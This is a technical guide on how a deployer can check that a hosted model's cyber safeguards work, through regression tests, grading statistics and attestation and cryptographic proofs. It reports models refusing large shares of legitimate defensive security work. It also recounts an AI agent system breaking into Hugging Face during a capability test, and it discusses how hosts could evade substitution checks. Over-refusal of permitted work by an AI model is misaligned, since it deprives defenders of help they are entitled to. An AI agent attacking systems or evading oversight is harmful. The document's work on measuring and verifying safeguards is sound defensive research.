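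Some methods send requests that are easier to notice than others. A host can easily distinguish repeated requests for one token after the letter "x" from normal traffic. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that a host could give those requests consistent answers, but argue that doing so would risk visible inconsistencies elsewhere and serious damage to its reputation. Zhu and colleagues use prompts from real conversations and send each one only once, which leaves less of a pattern. They have not tested their method against a host that fully understands it.

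Fang and colleagues generate new questions for each model and can reword them in several formats. Four such variants still detected every substitution the researchers tried, without false alarms. They do not claim that the method is secure against a host that recognises the questions perfectly. Lu and colleagues report that CertClaim resisted two evasive strategies: running a substitute in a permitted configuration, and sending only some sessions to a substitute.

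Larkfield can make its tests harder to recognize by building them from its own work. With its customers' permission, it could save a few hundred ordinary code changes and resubmit them at random times through the account and software its product uses. It should regularly replace some of them and collect reference answers for the new ones before testing with them. A host could treat these requests differently only if it could tell them apart from normal code reviews, which it might still do by noticing repeated code.

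## The deployer's own tests of the safeguards

To find out whether the cyber classifiers still act on its account, Larkfield has to send requests that should trigger them. A regression test is a test that programmers repeat after every change to catch anything that has stopped working. For safeguards, it measures the blocking rate (the share of prohibited requests that the service stops) and the wrongful blocking rate (the share of legitimate requests that it stops).

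### What a test string shows

The September 2025 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* said that developers could send a special string of characters to test how their application handled a refusal. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* explains that the string let them check awkward cases, such as a refusal partway through an answer, without writing a prohibited request. The string had stopped working by May 2026, and Anthropic no longer lists it.

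A test string is like the button on a smoke alarm, which tests the siren but not the smoke sensor. If Larkfield's software sent the string and recorded a refusal, Larkfield would learn that the refusal signal can reach its application, but not whether the classifier recognises a request for an exploit, because the string contains no such request.

### Permission to test

A provider invites customers to send a test string, but prohibited requests look like misuse to the provider, which may restrict the account. Anthropic charges for certain refused requests to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It doesn't charge for cyber refusals that arrive before any output, but they still count towards the customer's rate limits.

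Larkfield should read the current usage policy and get written permission before it starts testing. The permission should cover the number of requests, the dates, the project they come from and what Larkfield must do with any harmful answers. The safeguards should stay as they are during the test, because the looser settings for security professionals would not show how the safeguards work in Larkfield's product.

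Testing can also alter the result, because a provider may apply stricter refusals to users it has flagged, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra. If the test requests led a provider to flag Larkfield, the blocking rate would rise during the test, and Larkfield would overestimate the protection its ordinary traffic gets. Larkfield can check for this by sending the requests in random order over several days and comparing the blocking rate on the first day with the rate on the last.

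### Building the test

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) built matched requests from 430 known vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, the model had to find and explain the flaw in source code, write a proof of concept that triggers it, and write an exploit that achieves something an attacker would want. The researchers counted every explanation as safe and every exploit as risky. Some proofs of concept only crash a program, while others are nearly finished attacks, so three security experts rated each one from 1 to 4 by how far it would take an attacker. The researchers treated ratings of 1 and 2 as safe. Pairs of experts agreed 82% of the time on whether a proof of concept was safe.

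Larkfield can avoid most of these disagreements by leaving out borderline requests. Its test could work as follows:

1. Larkfield collects 1,000 published flaws that software makers fixed long ago. For each, it writes one request that the provider's policy clearly prohibits at the standard access level and one that the policy clearly allows, such as a review of the same code.
2. Two people label every request separately and discard any pair on which they disagree.
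3. Larkfield picks 200 pairs at random and keeps them private. Nobody looks at them when choosing prompts or settings.
4. It sends the other 800 pairs once each, through the same host, type of API, access level, system prompt and fallback setting as its product. Each request starts a new conversation.
5. It grades the responses by a rule that it wrote beforehand.
6. After a new model or classifier release, it sends the same requests again and compares the results pair by pair.

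Using old flaws limits the harm if a safeguard fails and the model writes a working attack. Larkfield's assistant only returns text, but a product that can run code needs more protection. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) advises organisations that test agents' cyber skills to limit permissions, use short-lived credentials and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying solely on prompts or the model's own safeguards to contain an agent.

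The private part is needed because the system may become tuned to the visible part. Larkfield might adjust its system prompt until the 800 visible pairs gave good results, or the provider might train a classifier on similar requests. An initial result may also fail to hold on new requests. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found a sizeable change in one model on 200 prompts, but on 400 new prompts it shrank to 3.8 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant after correction. Larkfield should use the private requests sparingly and replace them afterwards, because sending them reveals them to the host.

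### Grading the responses

Larkfield's grading rule has to cover classifier blocks, the model's own refusals, fallbacks, errors, and answers that are neither refusals nor much help.

| Response | Prohibited request | Legitimate request |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier stops the request | Stopped | Wrongly blocked |
| A fallback model answers | Note the classifier's decision, then grade the answer | Note the classifier's decision, then grade the answer |
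| The model writes a refusal | Stopped | Wrongly blocked |
| The model gives only harmless generalities | Stopped | Not helped |
| The model gives usable help | Not stopped | Allowed |
| Overload or a badly formed request | Correct any mistake and send it again | Correct any mistake and send it again |

Saebo and colleagues count a fallback as a refusal and end the task there. Larkfield also has to check the weaker model's answer, because its customer receives it. If that answer is harmful, the service has failed even though the classifier worked.

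A user can still get something useful from a task that ends in a refusal. Saebo and colleagues found 12 tasks in which the model refused after leaving a working proof of concept or exploit in its workspace. Claude Opus 4.8 accounted for eight of them and GPT-5.6 Terra for four. Of GPT-6 Astra's 865 refusals, 863 came immediately. If a product writes files, the grader therefore has to inspect them as well as the final message.

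The host labels most classifier blocks, which makes them easy to count, but a person or another model has to grade the text of the rest. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) compared a simple automatic grader, which searched for typical refusal phrases, with human judgments of 200 responses. The grader labelled 50% of the responses as refusals, the humans labelled 35%, and the two agreed on 80% of the responses. These figures imply that the grader missed about 5 of the 70 real refusals and wrongly counted 35 of the other 130 responses.

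Errors like these shift the measured rate and hide part of any change. Let *B* be the true blocking rate, *s* the share of stopped requests that the grader recognises, and *f* the share of answered requests that it wrongly counts as stopped. The measured rate is

*sB* + *f*(1 − *B*).

The measured fall in *B* is therefore the true fall multiplied by *s* − *f*. For the grader that Campbell and colleagues checked, *s* is about 0.93 and *f* is about 0.27, so a true fall of two points would be measured as a fall of about 1.3.

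A grader's errors can also make the blocking rate appear to change when it hasn't. Suppose the true rate is 99% for both the old and new versions, but the grader detects 99% of the old version's refusals and only 96% of the new version's, because the new version declines more politely. The measured rate would fall from about 98% to 95%. This could easily happen with a grader that checks only the start of a reply. In *Enmo Safety* (2026), such a grader missed refusals phrased as redirection and agreed with a language model's judgments on only 52% of 410 responses.

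Cutting answers short to save money makes grading harder. In one of Kaya's tests, which capped replies at 128 tokens, an automatic judge found harmful content in 21% of one model's replies, compared with an estimated 38% from human labelling. The human labellers counted replies that had clearly begun to give harmful help before the cap, while the judge tended to count only those that contained the finished content.

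Test results also depend on what the grader measures. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compares a grader that measures harmful content with one that measures compliance. As a small Llama model was trained further, its harmfulness score fell while its compliance score rose. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, also reports that conclusions varied considerably with the test set and the judge. Larkfield should use the same grader for both versions and have people check every response whose label changed, plus a random sample of the others.

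### How many requests are enough

Suppose the service stops all of 300 prohibited requests. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it were *p*, and the trials were independent, the chance of seeing no failure would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

Larkfield could then say with 95% confidence that the service fails on at most about 1% of requests like those in the test. One failure in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and three would raise it to about 2.6%.

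Larkfield needs more requests to detect a small decline. If the blocking rate falls from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the approximate number of requests required for each version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 to 80% power. For a fall from 99% to 97%, the formula gives about 770.

| Fall in the blocking rate | Requests needed for each version |
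|---|---|
| 99% to 95% | About 280 |
| 94% to 90% | About 720 |
| 99% to 97% | About 770 |
| 99% to 98% | About 2,300 |
| 94% to 92% | About 2,550 |

The formula is less accurate when failures are rare, and a more cautious test would need about 870 requests to detect the fall from 99% to 97%. The figures are for one comparison, so Larkfield would need more requests if it corrected for repeated testing.

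Larkfield would need far fewer requests to notice that a classifier has stopped running. If the share of prohibited requests with a cyber flag fell from 99% to 50% or lower, 15 requests per version would usually reveal the drop. Larkfield could send a small batch each week, with the provider's permission, and save the full test for new releases.

### Why repeated runs add less than they seem to

Larkfield might try to reach 300 trials by sending 30 prompts ten times each. But if the service stops a prompt once, it will probably stop the same prompt again, so the ten runs are not independent. Let *r* be the number of runs per prompt and *ρ* the correlation between two runs of the same prompt. The runs are worth about

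total runs / [1 + (*r* − 1)*ρ*]

independent trials. If *ρ* is 0.8, the 300 runs are worth about 37. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is then about 8%, not 1%. Three hundred slightly reworded versions of 30 prompts have the same problem.

Running a prompt several times helps Larkfield find prompts near the classifier's threshold. If the service stops a prompt in six of ten runs, a single run could have given either result. Larkfield might run 50 of its prompts ten times each to see how common such cases are, then report those runs separately from the 800 single runs.

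### Comparing two versions

Some labels will change between versions by chance. Kaya compared three small models with copies that stored the weights in 8 bits, a change that should hardly matter. The label changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate moved by at most 1.2 percentage points. Larkfield therefore shouldn't treat a few newly answered requests as proof of a weaker safeguard.

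Because Larkfield sends the same requests each time, it can use McNemar's test, which uses only the requests whose result changed. If the safeguards had not changed, a change in either direction would be equally likely. Suppose the service stopped 768 of 800 requests in July and 752 in October, with 28 requests going from stopped to answered and 12 going the other way. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1.7% of the time. Comparing only the totals would give a p-value of about 0.07, so Larkfield would miss the decline at the 5% level.

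Larkfield should also compare each layer separately. Across the seven closed models that Saebo and colleagues tested, provider filters and fallbacks, rather than the models' own refusals, accounted for 99.5% of 5,614 refusals. If a provider weakened a model's refusal training but left the classifiers on, the total blocking rate might hardly change. Larkfield's test would then support the attestation's clause on how well the service works, but it couldn't confirm the clause on refusal training.

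### Which changes weaken refusals, and who makes them

A deployer can weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, even on data with no harmful examples. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers trained three open-weight models for one pass through Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and sent them harmful requests without any jailbreak. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.30 and two Qwen2.5 models averaged 0.20 and 0.22, all substantially higher than before the training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety even after training on school mathematics problems, though a smaller one than after training on harmful data.

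The models may still recognise harmful requests after such training. *DataShield* (2026) could still separate harmful requests from benign ones using the models' internal activity, and it attributes the damage to a stronger tendency to comply. All these experiments tested open-weight models and general harms, so the numbers don't predict what would happen to Corvus 2. A deployer that fine-tunes its model should repeat the whole regression test after every training run. Classifiers outside the model may hide the damage for a time, but the deployer would be exposed if they failed.

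The host usually decides whether to quantise a model, unless the deployer runs its own copy. The effect of quantisation on refusals varies in size and direction. Kaya sent 400 jailbreak prompts to three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. The 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of them, down from 45.0% for the original, but it also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style. The other two models showed no significant change on these prompts. In a different test, the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful content in 24.2% of replies, up from 18.0% for the original. Another common 4-bit format made no significant difference to Llama-3.2-3B or Qwen2.5-3B. If a host says only that it uses "4-bit weights", the deployer therefore can't tell whether refusals have changed.

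Averages over several models can hide large changes in individual models. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average wrongful refusal rate on 250 safe prompts of 18.6% at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. Yet the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in one small Qwen model and fell by 15.2 percentage points in another.

A host can also quantise the key-value cache, the working memory in which its software keeps results from earlier parts of a conversation. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measures refusals on 320 harmful requests:

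| Model | Original | Cache at 4 bits | Cache at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 73.1% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 65.0% | 34.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.4% | 18.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.5% | 38.4% | 6.6% |

At 4 bits, the rates hardly changed, although some individual answers did. Mistral-7B complied with about 23 of the 114 requests it had previously refused, and refused about 16 that it had previously complied with. Two bits is an extreme setting, and a host that used it would probably notice worse answers of every kind.

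Larkfield itself writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that its software sends with every request. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested eight kinds of system prompt on 13 models. They wanted to know whether a prompt helps a model tell unsafe requests from safe ones or only makes it readier to refuse. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, *F* the share of safe ones that it refuses, and *z* the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. They calculated

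*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A higher *d*′ means that the model separates the two kinds of request better. A lower *c* means that it refuses more of both.

The prompts had a much larger effect on *c*. It averaged 0.30 with prompts that prioritized refusing unsafe requests and 0.55 with prompts that prioritized direct answers, and it was higher with the answer prompts for all 13 models. If *d*′ stayed at 2.4, models would refuse about 82% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones with the refusal prompts, and about 74% and 4% with the answer prompts. A deployer that asks for more direct answers could therefore unintentionally lower the refusal rate for unsafe requests by several percentage points. There is less evidence for the most advanced models, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each.

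Extra safety instructions can also weaken safeguards. In *Enmo Safety*, adding a set of them to GPT-5.3-Codex raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.0% to 3.3%. The same instructions lowered the success rate of prompt injections from 18.0% to 10.0%. In a prompt injection, hidden text in a document or web page takes control of the model. Larkfield should treat a new system prompt as a new version of its product and run the regression test before releasing it.

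A change in how customers describe their work could change how often a model refuses risky requests or completes safe ones, even if the provider changes nothing. Saebo and colleagues put short, realistic explanations of the user's purpose before 50 tasks. One of the four explanations cut GPT-5.6 Terra's refusals of risky requests from 54.5% to 20.8%. With the same explanation, Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, but it completed or attempted only 37.0% of the safe ones, down from 53.4%.

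### When safeguards block defenders

Defenders often need to discuss the same code and commands as attackers. Campbell and colleagues collected 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams protected live systems from professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of these legitimate requests overall. They refused 43.8% of requests about securing system configurations and 34.3% of those about malware analysis, but none about log analysis. When prompts contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", the models refused 30.5% of them, compared with 11.2% of the others. They also refused more often when users said they had authorisation, perhaps because attackers make the same claim.

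These rates come from the phrase-matching grader that Campbell and colleagues checked by hand. It labelled half of the checked responses as refusals, but only 12.2% of the whole collection, so the check can't be used directly to correct the overall figure. The differences between tasks are large enough to take seriously, though the models are old.

Newer services still block a lot of defensive work. Saebo and colleagues found that five of seven closed models refused every risky request but also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. GPT-6 Astra refused only 5 of the 430 requests to find and explain a flaw, but it refused every request for a proof of concept, including the 157 that the experts rated as less dangerous. In effect, its refusals depended mostly on the type of request and little on how much the answer would help an attacker.

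Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rate of wrongful blocking. It refused all the proofs of concept too and, judging by the published totals, about half of the requests to find and explain a flaw. Such requests resemble Larkfield's code reviews, which Anthropic says its safeguards permit. But the tasks gave the model tools and, in many cases, a vulnerable program to probe, so the classifiers may have reacted to something an ordinary review wouldn't contain. Anthropic warns that benign security work can trigger its cyber classifiers. In September 2026 it listed three categories of refusal, none of them cyber, in which it measures few false positives.

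Safeguards wrongly blocked defensive work after an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and exploit code. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers and finished the analysis, which would usually take days, in hours.

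OpenAI later disclosed that its models had carried out the attack during a capability test. As lawyers on Mondaq point out, OpenAI had switched off safeguards for that test, so in this incident the safeguards obstructed only the defenders. Hugging Face did not name the providers that blocked its requests or say how many requests they blocked. It said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own servers before an incident.

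Larkfield's legitimate set should therefore include difficult cases from its own business, such as reviews of code that fixes a known exploit. If the blocking rate rose from 97% to 99% while the share of wrongly blocked reviews rose from 2% to 20%, the attestation would still be true, but the product would be much less useful to customers.

### Why passing a fixed set doesn't show resistance to attackers

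Five of the models in *CyberDualEval* refused all 703 risky requests. If those requests were independent, the true failure rate for requests of the same kind would be below about 0.4%. But Saebo and colleagues sent each request only once, whereas an attacker can study a refusal and try something different to find the few requests that work. A random sample of ordinary requests may contain none of them.

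A model's behaviour on one kind of test can also be a poor guide to its behaviour on another. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, gave eight models 20 web security tasks, with five trials of each. Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate was 100% in a simple set-up with harmless practice targets and 0% in a more realistic one, where the researchers thought refusal was appropriate. GPT-5.2's rate dropped from 100% to 62%. A deployer that used only the simple set-up would have concluded that both models were extremely cautious.

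Larkfield could add new wordings and settings each quarter, but its staff shouldn't try to invent jailbreaks. That would probably exceed the provider's permission, and a failed attempt by inexperienced people would be weak evidence that a skilled attacker would also fail. Government institutes and specialist firms can do that work under agreements with the provider. If the service stops 792 of 800 requests, Larkfield can tell customers that on the test date the service stopped 99% of direct requests for prohibited help, sent once each through Larkfield's own configuration.

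## Signed model files, hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs

Larkfield tests the service by examining its answers. Cryptography offers more direct evidence because it can tie a claim to a specific set of files or a specific calculation, so that any later change makes a check fail. Larkfield can run many of these checks itself, but the provider or host has to produce the evidence.

### Signatures on model files

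A hash is a short number of fixed length that a program calculates from a file. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A digital signature links a text to its signer, who creates the signature with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the text has not changed since it was signed.

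A model usually consists of many files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The Coalition for Secure AI, in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), recommends that the model's producer sign a single manifest that lists the hashes of all the files. A deployer that downloads the model can then verify it in three steps:

1. It checks that the signature on the manifest comes from a producer it trusts.
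2. It calculates the hash of each file on its own disk.
3. It compares these hashes with the manifest and rejects the model if any of them differ.

Ideally the deployer repeats the check just before loading the model, since someone could alter the files after the download. Sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, can't change a file without making the check fail. Anyone who fine-tunes or quantises the model creates new files and has to sign a new manifest.

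A producer can also sign claims about how it trained the model or how the model scored on a test. The signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has edited it, but the claim can still be false. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a gate that checks such claims against the file's hash before a company uses the model, and quarantines or blocks the model if the evidence is inadequate. They have not yet tested the design, and accept that it could miss a subtle backdoor (a harmful behaviour that only a rare trigger sets off).

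A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can compare file hashes to confirm that it has the exact model the producer released, which black-box identity tests can only estimate. If the hashes match, the model's refusal training is also as released, but the deployer still has to supply its own classifiers and monitoring. The provider could send Larkfield a signed manifest for Corvus 2, but Larkfield would have no files to compare with it.

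### Hardware attestation step by step

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a region of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine. Even the host's own operating system can't read or change what runs there. But isolation alone does not tell a distant customer which code is inside, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out. Hardware attestation supplies that information:

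1. The host starts the enclave, and the processor measures the code and settings as they load. In a typical design, it adds each component to a chain:

   new measurement = hash(old measurement, hash(component)).

In hardware attestation, a change to any measured component changes the final measurement. To check that measurement, the customer's software first sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The processor then signs a report containing the final measurement, the nonce and a public key generated by the enclave. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The customer's software checks the signature, confirms that the nonce is its own, which rules out an old report, and compares the measurement with the value it expects. If everything matches, the customer encrypts its data with the enclave's public key so that only the enclave can read it. A provider can make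 the same checks before it releases the key to encrypted model weights.

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which need the same protection. NVIDIA, which sells these chips, says in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* that some of its current systems can protect up to eight linked GPUs and run a protected model at up to 98% of normal speed. For NVIDIA's previous generation, Zhou and colleagues cite an overhead below 7% for most requests, while *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites about 20%.

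Cohere, a Canadian AI company, already sells a service of this kind, called Model Vault Encrypted. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the customer runs a small program called a proxy. If the server has an AMD processor, the proxy checks the processor's report itself and uses NVIDIA's online service to check the GPU. If it has an Intel processor, an Intel service checks the evidence and issues a signed token valid for a few minutes. The proxy refuses to connect if the measurements don't match an approved policy. Every response also includes a certificate that the customer's software can check.

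A measurement is more useful if outsiders can examine the code behind it. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reported in September that Cohere planned to make the serving software open source. Cohere's documentation now describes the code as open and reproducibly built, meaning an outsider can compile it and get the same measurements. The measured parts include the firmware, the operating system kernel and the software that runs the model. Cohere's list does not mention model weights, safety classifiers or blocking thresholds, so a customer concerned about safeguards would have to ask whether the measured software determines which ones are used.

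The Weight Custody Manifest instead uses the same technique to protect a provider's weights from the company that runs them. OPAQUE, a firm that runs AI workloads in enclaves, released this open standard in September 2026. The provider encrypts its weights and signs a manifest that identifies them and lists the approved measurements of the serving software. A key broker releases the decryption key only to an enclave with an approved measurement. An enclave that fails to renew its authorisation regularly must stop serving and erase the key.

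This could help Larkfield because, if the provider approved only serving software that included release 7 of its classifiers, the cloud platform could not decrypt the weights in software that lacked them.

The standard is still a developer preview. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), OPAQUE says it ran the key exchange on an NVIDIA GPU and on AMD and Intel servers, but the public demonstration uses simulated hardware evidence. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE executive Imran Siddique describes one run in which the broker released a placeholder key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. This shows that the policy check works as designed, but it does not test the security of any hardware.

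### Safeguard tests inside an enclave

Often only a model's name connects a provider's test report with the service it sells. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to create a stronger link:

1. The provider sends its encrypted weights to an enclave, and an auditor sends encrypted test questions and grading code. Neither can read what the other sent.
2. The enclave hashes the weights, the questions and the code, runs the test, and signs a report that ties the result to those hashes. The report goes into a public log.
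3. When a customer uses the model later, another enclave loads the weights only if their hash matches the log. It signs a report with each answer that links the prompt, the answer, the model and the test result.

With this method, an outside auditor could keep a misuse test secret even from the provider, so the provider couldn't train its safeguards on the questions.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B in an enclave, and tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. On one benchmark, the model gave toxic answers to 2.4% of prompts, compared with 2.6% for a 16-bit version on an ordinary GPU. Because the enclave had no GPU, it produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on the GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. The researchers expect an enclave with a GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold.

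The tests covered the model alone. To cover Larkfield's attestation, the enclave would have to test Corvus 2 together with its classifiers, and the same combination would have to serve customers. A result for release 7 of the classifiers would not apply to release 8. The auditor should also require the log to include every run. Otherwise, the provider could repeat the test and publish only the best result.

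### Proofs about the calculation

Cryptographic proofs can provide similar evidence without requiring the deployer to trust a processor. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It can then attach a zero-knowledge proof to an answer. The proof shows that the committed model produced that answer from a given input, while keeping the weights secret.

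These proofs take much more computation to make than to check. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a process in which the provider's computer works through all the remaining terms of a calculation in each round and halves the number of terms left. A calculation with a billion terms takes about 30 rounds, and the computer processes about two billion terms in total. The customer checks only a short record of the rounds.

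zkLLM, a system from 2024, proved the calculations of models with up to 13 billion weights. A pass over 2,048 tokens took under 15 minutes on one data-centre GPU, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a proof for a model with 7 billion weights took 388 seconds to make and 2.4 seconds to check. The host also has to run the model in whole-number arithmetic, which is inefficient on modern GPUs.

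Cryptographic proofs have since been tested on considerably larger models. In *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), Anthropic and several academic partners presented FlashProve, a prototype for proving which model generated a response. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes about 21 seconds on one processor thread. The overhead per GPU was about 72 times that of ordinary serving software.

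Suppose Corvus 2 were the same size and each of Larkfield's 40,000 weekly requests had 1,024 tokens. At FlashProve's speed of about 110 tokens per second, one GPU could generate all the proofs in a little over four days, but Larkfield would have to download about 750 gigabytes of them. Larkfield could instead ask for proofs of a random 1% of the answers, but the host would have to commit to all its answers before it knew which ones Larkfield would choose.

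TOPLOC avoids most of the extra computation by having a verifier rerun the model. While the model answers, the host records compact hashes of its internal values. These hashes tolerate small rounding differences between machines but reveal a change in the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. The verifier can process the finished answer all at once, which is faster than generating it token by token. The verifier needs the weights, so Larkfield couldn't check Corvus 2 this way, but an auditor with access to them could.

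IMMACULATE lets the provider keep its weights private and limits overhead by checking only a few requests. The provider commits to a full-precision version of its model. For every answer, the host stores the scores used to choose the tokens and sends the customer a commitment to them. An auditor sends requests that look like ordinary traffic and asks for proof only after the answers arrive. The host then reruns those requests in full precision with the original tokens and proves how far the new scores differ from the stored ones. A substituted model causes much larger differences than rounding does.

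Suppose a host cheats on a share *α* of requests and the method detects each case with probability *q*. To catch the host with 95% probability, the auditor needs

*N* = log(0.05) / log(1 − *αq*)

audits. If *α* is 10% and *q* is 1%, *N* is about 3,000. Guo and colleagues detected at least 42% of answers from a smaller substitute model, which would bring *N* down to about 70. They detected as few as 1.3% of answers from a version with 8-bit weights.

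| System | What it proves | Largest model tested | What the host must do | Cost to the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | The committed model produced this output from this input | 13 billion weights | Commit to the weights, run the model in whole numbers and make a proof | Up to 15 minutes per 2,048 tokens on one GPU |
| FlashProve | The committed model produced this answer | 400 billion weights | Commit to the weights, which takes 39 minutes, and make a proof for each request | About 72 times ordinary serving, per GPU |
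| IMMACULATE | How far the scores behind an answer differ from those of the committed model | 70 billion weights | Store scores for every answer and rerun the audited requests | Up to 1% of throughput, plus 400 to 900 times the normal running time for each audited request |

Guo and colleagues say that IMMACULATE works without trusted hardware, but their prototype made its proofs inside an Intel enclave. They also assume that the host cheats to save money, but a version of Corvus 2 with weaker refusals could cost as much to run as the original. They did not test such a change.

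A bigger limitation for Larkfield is that all these systems prove things only about the main model. If the host removed a separate cyber classifier, the host's proofs would remain valid. In principle, a provider could commit to the classifier too and prove the whole sequence from request to response.

### What a report on the code-review service would have to measure

If Larkfield's provider agreed to run Corvus 2 and its safeguards in enclaves, the signed reports would have to cover more than the weights to support the attestation.

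| Part of the service | What the reports have to include | What could otherwise change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the Corvus 2 snapshot of 15 June | The host could load a version with weaker refusals |
| Classifier | Hash of release 7 and of the code that acts on its decisions | The classifier could run while the service ignored it |
| Threshold | Its value, or a commitment to it | The classifier could read every request and block almost none |
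| System prompt | Hash of Larkfield's full request and of any text the provider adds | An added instruction could make the model more compliant |
| Routing | The router's code and rules, including the fallback to Corvus 1 | Some requests could go to servers without classifiers |
| Access level | Larkfield's account settings at the time of the request | An exemption could lift a block for Larkfield alone |

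An attestation report may not reveal a change to the classifier's blocking threshold. Suppose the classifier gives each request a risk score from 0 to 1 and the service blocks anything above 0.50. If the provider raised the threshold to 0.99, the classifier's hash would stay the same. The start-up measurement would also stay the same if the software fetched its threshold from another server later. To reveal the change, the enclave would have to include the current threshold in its report for each response.

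To keep the threshold secret, the provider can publish hash(threshold, random number) and show the two inputs only to an auditor. If the hash covered only the threshold, anyone could hash all 101 two-decimal values from 0 to 1 and see which one matched.

The router needs its own enclave and should forward requests only to enclaves with approved measurements. The cloud platform can pass on Larkfield's encrypted requests without reading them. Larkfield's software should reject any response without a valid report, because otherwise the host could send a few requests to an unprotected server and leave out the reports. Responses from the fallback model need reports that name Corvus 1.

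Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a smaller version of such a system for *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They placed the code that applies a guardrail (a safety check on requests and answers) in an AWS enclave and signed a report for each response. Their checks caught every simulated attack, including 10 changes to the guardrail's code and 100 altered responses. Answers took 25% to 38% longer to generate, and each report added about a tenth of a second.

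In their content-safety test, however, the enclave called the guardrail model, Llama Guard 3, through an outside service, and the main model, GPT-5.1, also ran outside the enclave. The signed report therefore showed that the code requested a safety verdict and followed its stated rules, but the customer still had to trust the outside services to run the right models. If a provider measured only its router, Larkfield would likewise have to trust that the right models were running behind it.

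Account monitoring is harder to verify, because a report on one answer can't show that the monitoring is working. The provider would have to run the monitoring software in an enclave too, or let an outside auditor examine it.

Full coverage would let Larkfield enforce its attestation. Each new classifier release would change the measurement, and Larkfield's software would reject the new value until Larkfield added it to its approved list. Larkfield could wait for a test result of at least 92% before adding it. Even if the provider kept all its code secret, a measurement that stayed the same from July to October would be strong evidence that the measured parts had not changed.

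Attestation reports currently differ from vendor to vendor. OPAQUE (2026) has announced TRACE, a common format for recording which software ran, which policies applied and which tools an AI agent used. Like an AI bill of materials, such a record gives no information about components it doesn't list.

### Why a valid report does not show that a safeguard works

A signed report can show that release 7 read a request, scored it and applied the agreed threshold, but not that release 7 recognises requests for exploits. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* points out that hardware attestation establishes which code is running, not whether the code is benign. In Siddique's example, an approved program with a function that exports the model's weights still has that function after the hardware has verified it.

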